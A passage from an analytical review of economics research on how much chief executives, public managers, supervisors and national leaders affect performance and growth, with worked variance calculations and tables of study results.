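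- Extra variables needed to tell executives apart within companies: 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228
- Share of pure noise they explain: 2,228 / 20,348 = 10.9%

This calculation also shows that Fitza subtracted too much. The simulated profits are all noise, but noise makes up only about 54% of the variance in Quigley and Graffin's data, so overfitting should add about 6 points to the executives' share. Subtracting 6 from 18 leaves about 12%. Quigley and Graffin get a similar figure, 13.0%, using adjusted R-squared, a standard measure of fit that penalizes a model for each variable it uses.

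However, they prefer a multilevel model. It assumes that executives' effects follow a bell curve and estimates how wide the curve is, rather than estimating each executive's effect independently. In essence, it measures whether two years under the same executive are more alike than two years under different executives at the same company. In the random data they are not, and the model attributed 0.1% of the variance to executives, compared with 21.8% in the real data.

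### Whether luck lasts

The multilevel model gets the right answer for Fitza's simulated firms because luck in those firms starts afresh every year, but real luck often carries over from one year to the next. A new chief executive may benefit for years from a product a predecessor developed, or spend years dealing with a predecessor's mistakes. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who took over General Motors and inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches. They acknowledge that their model does not account for luck that coincides with an executive's tenure.

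They expect such luck to cancel out over many executives, since it should hide real differences about as often as it creates false ones. Luck does cancel out in averages, but it adds to the variance. Suppose half of all executives truly add 2 points to the return on assets and half subtract 2, and luck adds or subtracts 3 points for a whole tenure with equal probability. The four possible records are +5, −1, +1 and −5. Luck makes half of these records closer to average than the executives' true effects, but it raises the variance from 4 to 13.

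Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the executive's effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method researchers use. The most important assumption is how long luck lasts, and a calculation shows how sensitive the multilevel model is to it. The calculation assumes that each company has four chief executives in 20 years, each of whom serves five years and has no influence on profits. It also assumes that the correlation between one year's luck and the next is 0.5, between years two apart 0.25, and so on.

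- Average correlation between two years under the same executive: 0.31
- Average correlation between two years under different executives: 0.04
- Share of variance the model credits to executives: 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27, or 27%

So moderately persistent luck could account for more than the 21.8%. If luck had a year-to-year correlation of 0.3, the share wrongly credited to chief executives would be about 14%. Nobody can observe the true correlation directly, because five years of lasting luck look the same as five years of skill in a list of yearly profits. Quigley and Graffin's figure is about right if luck rarely lasts more than a year, but far too high if it often lasts for several.

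### Shuffling the executives

The shuffling test that Berry and Fowler used on mayors works for executives too, and it assumes nothing about how long luck lasts. It has four steps:

1. Use the identity of each year's leader to explain the outcome, and record the share of variance explained.
2. Shuffle the order in which each company's leaders served, keeping every term in one piece and at its true length.
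3. Repeat the first step with the shuffled terms.
4. Shuffle many times, and count how often a shuffled order explains more than the real one.

A company might return 8%, 8% and 4% in three successive years, with one chief executive in charge for the first two and another for the third. Grouping the years by the executives' real terms explains all of the variance in returns. Shuffling the terms, so that the second executive serves the first year instead, explains only 25%. A single company could fit this pattern by chance, but if real terms fit better than shuffled ones across hundreds of companies, then results must tend to change when leaders do. A long boom does not bias this comparison, because the boom stays in the data and the shuffled terms pick up as much of it as the real ones, whereas the random numbers Fitza used in 2014 contained no booms.

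The test works only when executives' terms differ in length. If two executives each served two years out of four, both orders would divide the years in the same way and so explain the company's results equally well. The test could also mislead if boards fired executives for bad luck. But a return on assets one standard deviation higher lowers a chief executive's chance of being replaced the next year by only half a percentage point, from an average of about 11%. In simulations with that much firing, the test did not give false alarms more often than it should.

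Berry and Fowler ran the test on companies, governments and sports teams. The table shows some of their results. The P value is the proportion of shuffled orders that explained more than the real order, so a low value is evidence that leaders matter.

| Leaders | Outcome | Explained by real terms | Explained by shuffled terms (average) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 0.411 |
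| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 16.9% | 14.8% | 0.030 |
| National leaders | Economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.003 |
| US governors | State revenue | 43.2% | 15.2% | below 0.001 |
| US governors | Income per person | 16.6% | 15.4% | 0.239 |
| US mayors | Violent crime | 16.2% | 16.6% | 0.690 |
| Pro football coaches | Wins | 35.0% | 31.8% | 0.015 |
| Pro basketball coaches | Wins | 41.5% | 31.5% | below 0.001 |

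The company data cover nearly 600 large American firms from 1970 onward. Chief executives' actual terms explained return on assets slightly less well than randomly shuffled terms did on average. Of nine outcomes, including investment, debt and advertising, only cash holdings passed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If the nine tests were independent, at least one would pass by luck about 37% of the time. Berry and Fowler find little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance, but they add that firms may be choosing executives of similar quality.

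In politics, national leaders had a clear effect overall, but not in countries that were democracies throughout. Governors differed in how much money they raised and in their states' property crime, but not in income or employment. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans barely changed those differences. Mayors had no detectable effect on any of six outcomes, even in cities whose charters give them more power.

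Coaches had the most consistent effects, influencing wins in all six sports settings that Berry and Fowler studied: professional football, basketball, baseball and hockey, and college football and basketball. A coach has one clear goal, a great deal of control, and many games each season against known opponents. Winning one standard deviation more games also cuts a professional football coach's chance of being replaced by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%.

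Even in football, it takes years for a coach's record to become convincing evidence of skill. Only 5 of 10,000 simulated leagues in which coaches had no effect produced a record as good as Bill Belichick's in his first 17 seasons with the New England Patriots. But after four seasons, no coach in the league's history had a record that Berry and Fowler could confidently distinguish from luck.

The results for coaches show that the test can detect leader effects, so a lack of sensitivity doesn't explain the result for chief executives. Berry and Fowler report that the test reliably detects effects of 15% in most settings and is almost certain to detect effects of 25%, but can easily miss effects of 5%. Like their 24% for national leaders, these percentages behave more like ratios of standard deviations than shares of variance. In their simulations, leader effects that they count as a tenth of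 the variation have a standard deviation one ninth that of the noise, which is barely 1% of the variance. As shares of variance, their 15% is roughly 2 to 3% and their 25% is roughly 6 to 10%, so a true executive share of 21.8% should have been unmistakable.

The absence of an effect in this test is weaker evidence against lasting improvements than it first appears, because the test may have used the growth of return on assets rather than its level. Berry and Fowler say that they coded outcomes as growth from the previous year, but also that they followed Bertrand and Schoar's coding for companies. If they used growth, an executive who raised return on assets once and kept it high would have one excellent year followed by several ordinary ones, and the test could miss the improvement. Their low percentages make it plausible that they used growth. The chief executive's identity explains 13.6%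 of the variance in their data before any allowance for the company, compared with nearly 53% in Quigley and Graffin's data.

A more recent paper, *CEOs and Firm Performance* (Koren, Orban and colleagues, 2025), uses records of every Hungarian firm and chief executive from 1992 to 2022 to compare real changes of executive with imaginary ones. It assigns the imaginary changes at random to firms whose leadership was stable, and uses them as a baseline. Any difference after an imaginary change must come from noise, lasting or not, since nobody new arrived. The paper also treats operational decisions as the executive's and strategic decisions as the owners'. In many small firms, the person with the title of chief executive may not make the choices that call for the most judgment.

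### The share that survives

If we correct only for luck that lasts a single year, the chief executive accounts for about 13% to 22% of the variance in return on assets, or around 30% by CEO in Context, which also credits the executive with some of the company's lasting strengths. The share falls sharply if we allow for luck that lasts longer. It is almost zero in Fitza's 2017 analysis, and Berry and Fowler found no detectable effect.

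Fitza's earlier estimate of 3.9% to 5.0% lies in between, partly because two errors offset each other. It subtracts too much for luck that lasts a year and nothing for luck that lasts longer. It is still a sensible upper end for a cautious range of zero to about 5%, because luck with products, lawsuits and commodity prices routinely affects profits for several years. Preferring an estimate of 13% or more means assuming that this lasting luck has little effect.

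A share of 4% is enough to matter to a company. Without the most extreme results, return on assets in Quigley and Graffin's sample has a standard deviation of 7.64 points and an average of 4.63%. For a company with $10 billion of assets:

- Total variance: 7.64² = 58.4
- The executives' part: 4% of 58.4 = 2.3
- One-standard-deviation effect: √2.3 = 1.5 points of return on assets
- In money: about $150 million a year, on top of an average profit of $463 million

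The same conversion turns Quigley and Graffin's 21.8% into 3.6 points, or about $360 million a year.

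## What happens when managers fall ill, move or are trained

Yearly profits alone don't show whether a chief executive is skilled or has had several years of good luck. Researchers can learn more by studying what happens when executives fall ill, because illness usually has little to do with the company's results. They have also followed managers from one workplace to another and, in one experiment, gave firms better methods instead of changing their managers.

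### Chief executives in hospital

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, linked hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. They compared each firm's results in years when its chief executive was hospitalised with its results in other years under the same chief executive. A ten-day stay lowered operating profit as a share of assets by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of the average. Investment also fell, and the risk of financial distress rose. Medical bills are unlikely to explain the drop, since the government pays for more than 95% of Danish hospital spending.

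The damage does not grow evenly with the length of the stay. An earlier version of the study, *Estimating the Value of The Boss* (2011), covered 8,798 firms with average sales of about $25 million. These are the average returns before any adjustment:

| Days the chief executive spent in hospital that year | Operating return on assets |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| 1 | 9.6% |
| 5 to 9 | 8.3% |
| 10 to 19 | 7.7% |
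| 20 or more | 7.9% |

Stays of two to four days made no visible difference either. After adjustment, stays of at least five days lowered the return by 0.72 points, and stays of at least ten days by 1.12 points, about 12% of the usual profit. The effect was smaller after a year and disappeared after two. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, gives similar figures for the larger sample, with a 7% fall in profitability for stays of five to seven days and a one-point fall in return for stays of ten days or more. The 0.5-point estimate is probably lower because it comes from fitting a straight line to stays of all lengths, and in the 2011 version stays of 30 days or more did no clear additional harm. Firms may find ways to cope once they know the boss will be away for a long time.

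Employees who spend four to six days in hospital miss an average of 39 days of work a year, compared with seven for those who are not hospitalised. The studies therefore measure the effect of losing the chief executive for a month or more.

Poor results might also cause illness, or prolong it. Executives of thriving firms may hurry back to work, so Bennedsen and colleagues predicted the length of each hospital stay from how often other Danish patients with the same diagnosis had long ones. In the paper's 2011 version, the estimated effect was about two and a half times as large with this method, though much less precise. The results also held for illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and for the deadliest diseases, whose treatment few people would delay until a quiet year. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large.

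The hospital studies measure the value of having the usual chief executive at work, which includes hours and energy as well as judgment. They don't measure how much a better chief executive would add, because a firm could lose money whenever its chief executive is ill even if everyone who could do the job were equally good. They may also miss much of what judgment is worth, because a well-chosen product or factory keeps earning money while the person who chose it is ill.

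Some signs suggest that it matters who the executive is. In the 2011 version, firms whose chief executives had been to college did worse on every measure when those executives were in hospital, while other firms had clear declines only in assets and investment. This may be because abler executives are harder to do without, but it may also be because graduates run firms that need more attention. Profits did not clearly fall when newly appointed executives were in hospital. Sales rose when the longest-serving executives were in hospital, which suggests that some firms were better off without them.

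Deaths show the effect of replacing an executive more directly. Suppose shareholders expect a chief executive to add $300 million to a firm's value after pay, and the likely successor to add $200 million. If the executive dies suddenly, the firm's market value should fall by the difference, $100 million. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023; revised May 2026), a working paper, found that many deaths cause large changes in share prices. Shareholders seem to have thought that some of the dead executives added value and that others suited the firm poorly or cost too much. But share prices reflect shareholders' expectations, which can be wrong.

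### Executives who change firms

Studies of managers who change firms compare one person's results with another's. Bertrand and Schoar estimated how much each of roughly 500 executives raised or lowered results, after adjusting for the year, the firm and the firm's size. An executive at the 75th percentile raised return on assets by about 3 percentage points, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by about 3. If the effects followed a bell curve, that spread would imply a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. Bertrand and Schoar report 7 points because some of their estimates are extreme, and luck inflates both figures.

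A more informative test is how well an executive's record at one firm predicts their record at the next. When the first firm earned 3 points more than expected, the second earned about 0.9 points more than expected on average. Financial habits carried over much more strongly. When the first firm's cash holdings were unusually high or low, about three quarters of the difference reappeared at the second firm. For dividend payouts, the share was about four fifths.

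Fee and colleagues object to this design because boards may choose a manager and a change of policy together. The timing of policy changes does not rule this out, since Bertrand and Schoar concede that a board might wait for the new manager before carrying out its plan.

Their own test found no unusual policy shifts after departures outside the firm's control. These were deaths, ill health and, in some parts of the test, ordinary retirements. *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), their summary of an early version of the paper, covers 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and reports no significant unusual change in profitability either. The published version adds that managers do not seem to carry a style from one employer to another.

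After other departures, firms changed policy more when they probably had a larger pool of candidates. This suggests the person does matter, since a board with more choice can find someone better suited to its plan. But it also means some of the judgment that Bertrand and Schoar's method attributes to executives belongs to the boards that hired them.

Fee and colleagues' results do not show that executives are interchangeable, because a board that likes its current strategy will probably look for a similar successor when an executive dies. Their finding on profitability is also hard to reconcile with the share price reactions that Jenter and colleagues found. Shareholders may have misjudged the executives, or the effects on profits may have been too slow or too small to detect among ordinary fluctuations.

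Time and fit complicate all these comparisons. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020) divides chief executives into "leaders", who hold high-level meetings across many parts of the firm, and "managers", who mostly meet individually with people from its core functions. Firms that hired leaders did better, but a new chief executive took three years to make a difference. In the study's model, the productivity gap arises because some firms that needed a leader had a manager, not because leaders were better for every firm. If so, part of the apparent difference in ability is a difference in fit, and an executive who does well at one firm may be ordinary at the next.

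### Managers in public bodies

Government offices can be easier to compare than companies, because many do the same work under the same rules. In *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Fenizia (2022) studied the Italian social security agency, which handles claims for pensions, unemployment benefits and similar programs. The sample in Fenizia's 2020 working paper has 111 main offices and 383 local branches. Fenizia measures productivity as the number of claims, weighted by complexity, that an office processes per full-time worker.

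Managers move between these offices, partly because an anti-corruption law requires managers of main offices to rotate every five years. Fenizia compared each office's productivity under different managers and each manager's results in different offices. She found no evidence that managers went to offices that particularly suited them or that were already improving. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised an office's productivity by 10%.

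After a correction for noise, managers accounted for 9% of the variance in productivity, about a third as much as lasting differences between offices. The 10% figure describes the same effect as a standard deviation. The square root of 0.09 is 0.3, so 10% is 0.3 times the standard deviation of productivity across offices, which is therefore about 33%.

These managers rarely fired anyone, could not decide on investment, and worked under a hiring freeze for the whole period. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring when a better manager took over. Fenizia cites anecdotes of senior workers leaving after better managers gave the more prestigious and better-paid tasks to other people. The office kept up its output without new staff or more overtime, and the quality of its work did not suffer. If the entire 10% gain came from these departures, an office would be handling the same number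 of claims with about 9% fewer people.

Fenizia also estimates that the agency could raise its output by at least 6.9% by moving its best managers to its largest and most productive offices. A manager who raises output by 10% adds 1,000 claims in an office that handles 10,000, and 5,000 in one that handles 50,000. Instead, the agency tended to have its best managers in its least productive offices, perhaps to reduce inequality between regions.

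Keeping good managers matters too. *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2014 limit on top public salaries in Italy. Managers subject to the cap became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, and the most productive were especially likely to leave. By the paper's estimate, the reform lowered the productivity of public management by about 2% and saved only 0.1% of public employment costs.

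Officials who buy goods for the state also differ widely in the prices they pay. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) used 16 million public purchases in Russia to compare the prices buyers paid for narrowly defined items. Individual officials and the organizations they worked for together accounted for 39% of the variation in price. Buyers who paid less also tended to get better quality, so they were not just buying cheaper versions.

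The 39% covers people and organizations together. It is a share of variance, so the effect in standard deviations is its square root, about 0.62. If prices for the same item varied with a standard deviation of 30%, a made-up figure, then a combination of official and organization one standard deviation better than average would pay about 19% less. If officials accounted for half of the 39%, a better official alone would lower prices by about 13%. The estimate fell from 60% in a 2018 version to just over 40% in a 2019 version and then to 39%.

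In English hospitals, by contrast, Janke, Propper and Sadun found little evidence that top directors affect what hospitals produce (*The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, 2019). One of their methods, described in an earlier version of the paper (*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, 2018), follows chief executives who moved between hospitals. They also tested whether good directors tend to go to struggling hospitals, which could have hidden an effect, and found that this did not explain the result. Directors' pay did differ, so employers apparently thought some were better than others.

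One likely reason for the contrast is the size of the organizations. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, Janke and colleagues point out that the clearest successes come from small organizations, such as schools, or from organizations with simple tasks. They count Fenizia's offices among these. English hospitals average 4,500 employees. The Italian agency has about 30,000 employees and nearly 500 offices in the sample, which is at most about 60 people per office on average. A manager can know what each of 60 people does, but a hospital chief executive has to work through several layers of other managers, doctors and nurses, who also make decisions.

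Managers' effects are harder to produce and detect in complex organisations. An Italian office produces one kind of product, while a hospital runs emergency care, planned surgery, training and much else. A chief executive might shorten waiting times by spending more, and the two changes could cancel out in an overall score. Fenizia reports that Janke and colleagues did combine their measures of hospital production into a single index.

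Hospital executives may have had little freedom to act, but limited discretion is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because Fenizia's managers could not hire and still made a large difference. Those managers did directly control who did which task, and buyers in Russia also deal directly with the purchases they manage. Control over the decisions that produce the measured result may matter more than broad powers.

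A small percentage effect could still be valuable in a hospital. If a better chief executive raised the output of a 4,500-person hospital by 1%, the gain would equal that from 45 extra workers, whereas a 10% gain in an office of 60 is worth only six. Yet a study could easily miss a 1% effect, especially since England has few large hospitals for executives to move between. The hospital evidence therefore counts against large percentage effects from chief executives of complex organizations, but it does not show that the choice of executive doesn't matter.

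### Supervisors and methods that anyone can copy

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) studied supervisors much further down the hierarchy, in technology-based service work at a single company. It had daily productivity figures for 23,878 workers, according to a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Replacing a boss from the bottom 10% with one from the top 10% raised a team's output by more than adding one worker to a team of nine would. Workers with better bosses were also less likely to leave the firm.

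A tenth worker adds about 11% to the output of a team of nine. If the quality of bosses follows a bell curve, the average boss in the top tenth is about 3.5 standard deviations better than the average boss in the bottom tenth. One standard deviation is then worth at least about 3% of output (11% divided by 3.5). This is less than the 10% in Italy, but the true figure could be higher because "more than one worker" is only a minimum.

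All these studies of movers and supervisors measure the combined effect of everything a manager brings to the job. That includes judgment, such as knowing which of two employees can handle a difficult case, and methods that other people could learn, such as counting stock every evening. When a manager leaves, the firm loses that person's judgment but can keep the methods and teach them to its other managers.

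In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested the effect of methods of management on their own by giving randomly chosen textile plants in India free advice from management consultants. The trial ran from 2008 to 2011 and included 17 firms, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. Plants that adopted the recommended practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year compared with a control group. They improved quality and efficiency and held less inventory. Within three years, the firms that received advice had also opened more plants.

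The gain came from consulting and did not require finding more talented managers. It is larger than the effect in the Italian offices of a manager one standard deviation better than average, although textile plants with poor methods had more room to improve. With only 17 firms, the exact size of the gain is uncertain. But random assignment rules out the main objection to studies of managers who move, because no board chose which plants would change.

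Bloom and colleagues conclude that the firms had not already adopted the profitable new methods mainly because they lacked information. In a 2011 version of their paper, they describe modern management as a technology that spreads slowly, and say that many Indian firms did not know about it or did not know that it worked. Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business, partly because well-managed firms had too little managerial time to expand.

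Part of what researchers measure as a manager's talent may therefore be knowledge of good methods. In anecdotes from the Italian offices, productive managers enforce break times, oversee employees directly, use figures to check how the office is doing and reassign work. The agency could put the first three in a manual, but reassigning work well is harder to write down because it depends on the people in the office. Nobody has measured how much of the variance in managers' effects comes from methods that others could copy. If it were half, a manager one standard deviation better in everything else would still add about 7% (10% divided by the square root of 2).

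The Russian data show that a rule can also make up for weak officials. Best and colleagues found that a policy giving domestic suppliers an advantage in bidding improved results substantially, but only when ineffective officials applied it. A good official therefore makes less difference where such a rule is in force. The same probably applies to management methods. A skilled manager may stand out much more in a plant with no system for tracking defects than in a plant where everybody already uses a good one.

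### How the effects compare

Fenizia's estimate for office managers and the figure derived from Lazear and colleagues are the easiest to compare, since both measure how much work a group of people gets done. Bertrand and Schoar measure profit. Their figure looks larger than the 1.5 to 3.6 points for American chief executives calculated from variance shares of 4% and 21.8%, but the average return is also higher in their sample, at 16% compared with less than 5% in Quigley and Graffin's. The Danish and Indian results do not belong in the table because they measure the effects of an absence and a training program rather than differences between managers.

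How much a productivity gain adds to profit depends on how much the firm spends on wages. Suppose a better manager raises productivity by 10%, so that the firm can produce the same output with 9% fewer people. If the firm's yearly wage bill equals 30% of its assets, it would save 2.7% of its assets a year, which is in the same range as the estimates for chief executives. A firm with a wage bill of 5% of assets would save less than 0.5% of its assets.

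| Managers | Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian social security office managers | Claims processed per worker | 10% | Supervisors |
| Supervisors at a service company | Team output | At least 3% (derived) | Office managers |
| Executives who changed firms | Return on assets | 4.4 points (derived from quartiles) or 7 points (as published), both including luck | Other profit estimates, with caution |
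| Russian public buyers and their organizations | Price paid for the same item | 0.62 of the standard deviation in price | None of the others |
| Directors of English hospitals | Hospital production | Little evidence of any effect | Office managers, roughly |

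## How much national leaders change growth and policy

Jones and Olken found that the choice of national leader changes a country's economic growth rate by about 1.5 percentage points a year, at least in countries where leaders face few checks on their power. They found this effect even though national leaders work through more layers of people than the heads of English hospitals do, and also have to cope with wars, harvests and world prices. Later studies have tried to work out which leaders made the difference, and whether they did so through skill.

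### Growth before and after a leader's death

Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 65 died in office of natural causes, 12 died in accidents and 28 were assassinated. The study uses 57 of the natural and accidental deaths, leaving out those that came too close in time to another or lacked growth data. Heart disease was the most common cause.

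A heart attack can come in a boom or a slump, so the timing of these deaths should be unrelated to the economy. Jones and Olken checked this by trying to predict the deaths from economic data. Growth, investment, trade and government spending in the previous year did not predict them. The exchange rate seemed to, but only because of a few huge devaluations in other years. The leaders who died were eight years older than the typical leader but otherwise similar.

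Jones and Olken averaged growth over the five years on each side of a death, and left out the year of the death itself, since the loss of a leader can disrupt an economy for a while. The variance of the change in growth was 31% higher than ordinary fluctuations would produce. Annual growth in these countries has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the size of the leader effect follows from these two numbers:

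- Ordinary variance of the change: 2 × 6² / 5 = 14.4, a standard deviation of 3.8 points
- Variance around leaders' deaths: 14.4 × 1.312 = 18.9, a standard deviation of 4.3 points
- Excess variance: 18.9 − 14.4 = 4.5
- One-standard-deviation effect: √(4.5 / 2) = 1.5 points of growth a year

The last line divides by two because the change in growth depends on the quality of two leaders, the one who died and the successor. This assumes their qualities are unrelated. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, with a correlation of 0.5, the effect rises to 2.1 points. Even 1.5 points a year would make a country's income per person 16% higher after ten years.

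The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the effect might suggest, because the typical change in growth rises only from 3.8 to 4.3 points. If leaders made no difference, Jones and Olken's main test would still produce a result this strong about 6% of the time. A second test, which ranks each change against changes in the same country in other years, would do so about 2% of the time. Excluding leaders who had served less than two years makes the evidence stronger. Jones and Olken also repeated the comparison at false dates, five and six years before the real ones, and found nothing unusual.

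A test of variance can suggest that leaders matter without showing whether the new leaders were better. If growth rises by 5 points after two leaders' deaths and falls by 5 points after two others, the average change is zero, but every change is large. The real data look much like this, with an average change of −0.1 points. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. In Mozambique, it rose from −7.7% under Samora Machel to 2.4% after his. Declines in other countries offset these gains. A 2004 draft by Jones and Olken reported that growth appeared to improve when autocrats died, but the 2005 version found only a slight rise that could be due to chance.

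### Where leaders have more freedom to act

Jones and Olken estimate that, among the 29 autocrats in their sample, a leader one standard deviation better adds 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. They found no detectable effect for the 22 democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature.

These groups are small, so the contrast between autocrats and democrats is less certain than it looks. In a rough test, luck alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in eight (P ≈ 0.12). If growth in a democracy varies by 2.6 points from year to year, 22 deaths are also too few to rule out a moderate one-standard-deviation effect of about 1 point. Using a different method, Easterly and Pennings estimate a similar effect of 1.04 points in established democracies. Their estimate for all other countries is 1.35 points, though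 the difference between the two is not statistically significant.

Two other studies had results similar to Jones and Olken's. Using a shuffling test, Berry and Fowler found an effect of leaders on growth overall, but not in lasting democracies. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied European monarchs from the 10th to the 18th century. Their sample has 399 monarchs from 13 states, according to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026). Abler monarchs had more successful states where their power was largely unchecked, but their ability made no difference where parliaments limited them. This study is the best evidence that discretion matters, because it compares rulers who held the same kind of post under different limits.

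But freedom from checks is not enough by itself. Jones and Olken found no effect even for autocrats in the poorest third of countries. They suggest that a ruler of a very weak state may be unable to change much. A president who can issue any order has little discretion in practice if officials do not carry the orders out.

Parliaments and courts block good decisions as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken point out that democratic institutions might have prevented Machel's disastrous policies, but might also have held back successful ones in Singapore and in China under Deng Xiaoping. The same limits would apply to a leader who had superhuman judgment or took advice from an AI that did.

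### Inflation, democracy and war

Leaders' deaths also changed some policies. Inflation showed the clearest effect, shifting by unusual amounts after the deaths of autocrats but not detectably after the deaths of democratic leaders. The broad money supply changed too. In many autocracies the leader probably controls the central bank and can change inflation without anyone else's consent. Jones and Olken found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict. They had less data on these, with tariff rates available for only 16 of the 57 deaths, and wars are too rare for a sample this small to show much.

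In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the same two economists studied the assassinations they had left out earlier. Because assassins may be responding to a crisis, Jones and Olken compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Once an assassin has fired a gun or set off a bomb, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. For example, Hitler survived an attempt in November 1939 because he left a Munich beer hall a few minutes before a bomb exploded.

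"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" covers 298 assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt on one. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. The results for war were weaker. Successful assassinations seemed to make small conflicts worse and may have ended large wars sooner.

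The comparison measures the gap between success and failure, so part of that gap could come from autocrats who survive and then crack down on their opponents. The comparison still shows that one person's survival can affect how a country is governed for years. This complicates the findings on growth, because if an autocrat's death leads to elections and new laws, the growth that follows reflects the new institutions as well as the new leader's decisions. Mozambique moved toward multi-party democracy, free markets and peace with its insurgents after Machel died, so no one can say how much of its recovery came from his successor's judgment.

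### Why so few leaders stand out

Studies of deaths in office cannot measure a particular leader's effect, which is what voters, aid donors and historians usually want to know. Easterly and Pennings therefore estimated how much each leader since 1950 contributed to growth. They took the country's average growth during the leader's term and subtracted the region's average growth in the same years, so that an Asian leader wouldn't get credit for a boom across Asia. Next they compared the result with growth under the country's other leaders, to allow for lasting advantages such as geography. Finally they shrank the estimate toward zero, by more when the leader served briefly or the country's growth was erratic.

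Only 44 of the 646 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete data differed clearly from zero, 26 of them for the better and 18 for the worse. These figures come from the 2020 working paper. The version that appeared in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2025 uses a new method for measuring the uncertainty. Some of the 44 are famous, and others are surprising:

| Leader | Years counted | Average growth | Estimated contribution |
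|---|---|---|---|
| Seretse Khama, Botswana | 15 | 9.56% | +3.25 points |
| Hayato Ikeda, Japan | 4 | 8.65% | +2.84 |
| Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore | 30 | 6.26% | +2.11 |
| Bertie Ahern, Ireland | 11 | 5.32% | +1.98 |
| Park Chung Hee, South Korea | 19 | 6.42% | +1.80 |
| Richard Nixon, United States | 6 | 1.83% | −1.34 |
| Mobutu Sese Seko, Congo | 31 | −3.20% | −1.98 |
| Raoul Cédras, Haiti | 3 | −9.85% | −3.53 |

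Many people consider Deng Xiaoping the most successful autocrat of the century, but he ranks only 186th in Easterly and Pennings's estimates. China's growth has been very erratic, and it was also high under most of its other leaders, which lowers the estimate for Deng. Easterly and Pennings accept that their method is unfair to anyone who changed a country permanently. If Deng's reforms caused the growth under his successors, the method counts that achievement against him. Hambrick and Quigley made the same complaint about measures of chief executives.

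Autocrats do not dominate the list, although they seem to differ more from one another than democratic leaders do. Democrats make up 27% of the 646 leaders and 36% of the 44. The reason is that growth is also much noisier in autocracies. Leaving aside lasting differences between countries, this is how much of the variation in leaders' six-year records would be real:

- Outside established democracies: 1.35² / (1.35² + 4.99² / 6) = 31%
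- Established democracies: 1.04² / (1.04² + 2.62² / 6) = 49%

In both fractions, the first number is the one-standard-deviation effect of a leader and the last is the yearly noise in growth. An autocrat's record is therefore a worse guide to their contribution, even though that contribution tends to be larger. Growth in Chad averaged about −16% a year for three years under Goukouni Oueddei, and Easterly and Pennings still could not rule out that he had no effect.

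Leaders still seem to differ in how they affect growth. Easterly and Pennings estimate that, across all leaders, one who is a standard deviation better than average adds 1.33 percentage points to growth, close to the estimate from deaths in office. In their simulations, about 40% of leaders would stand out if the yearly noise in growth were 1 point instead of 5. Because growth data are so noisy, a government that copied the methods of successful autocrats, or trained an AI on their decisions, would often be copying lucky leaders.

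### Harmful and beneficial autocrats

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, tested whether growth under each of 661 autocrats was significantly above or below a common benchmark, using data from 1858 to 2010. By luck alone, 2.5% of autocrats should fall at each extreme. They found 6.8% at the bottom, significantly more than luck would produce, and 3.3% at the top, which was not a significant excess. The pattern held when they changed the definition of autocracy, allowed for delayed effects or controlled for commodity prices.

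Rizio and Skali conclude that autocrats harm growth far more often than they help it. But the benchmark may explain much of the imbalance, because the average autocrat's growth was about 0.8 points below it. Suppose all autocrats were equally good, each with expected growth 0.8 points below the benchmark, and each served nine years with yearly noise of 5 points. Each autocrat's average growth would then have a standard error of 5 / √9 = 1.7 points, so about 7% would look significantly harmful and fewer than 1% significantly beneficial. A general disadvantage of autocracy could therefore produce the 6.8% found harmful without any unusually bad autocrats. The 3.3% found beneficial is more than this calculation predicts, although some of those successes may be luck in countries with especially erratic growth.

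Rizio and Skali also found that growth fell by roughly 7 to 10 points when the harmful autocrats took power, though this is partly because they had selected those leaders for poor growth during their rule. When the beneficial ones took power, growth rose by an estimated 3 to 6 points or so, but the standard errors were 3 to 5 points and the increases were not statistically significant. Rizio and Skali infer that these leaders mostly benefited from a boom that had already begun. However, a comparison this imprecise could easily miss a real gain of 2 points.

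Their results on recessions are more striking. Nearly 15% of autocrats had significantly more years in which the economy shrank by 2% or more, and none had significantly fewer. Autocracy's general disadvantage probably explains part of this too. Still, if an unchecked leader can shrink an economy faster than any leader can grow it, much of the value of a leader's good judgment may come from avoiding disasters.

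### Skill or aims

A leader who pursues his own interests can ruin an economy without making any mistakes. Rizio and Skali report that income per person in Congo fell by more than half under Mobutu, while he amassed around $5 billion. His relatives took $71 million from the national bank in 1977 alone. Mobutu stayed in power for more than thirty years, which suggests he had considerable skill at getting what he wanted. Better judgment might have made him richer or more secure without making the country better off.

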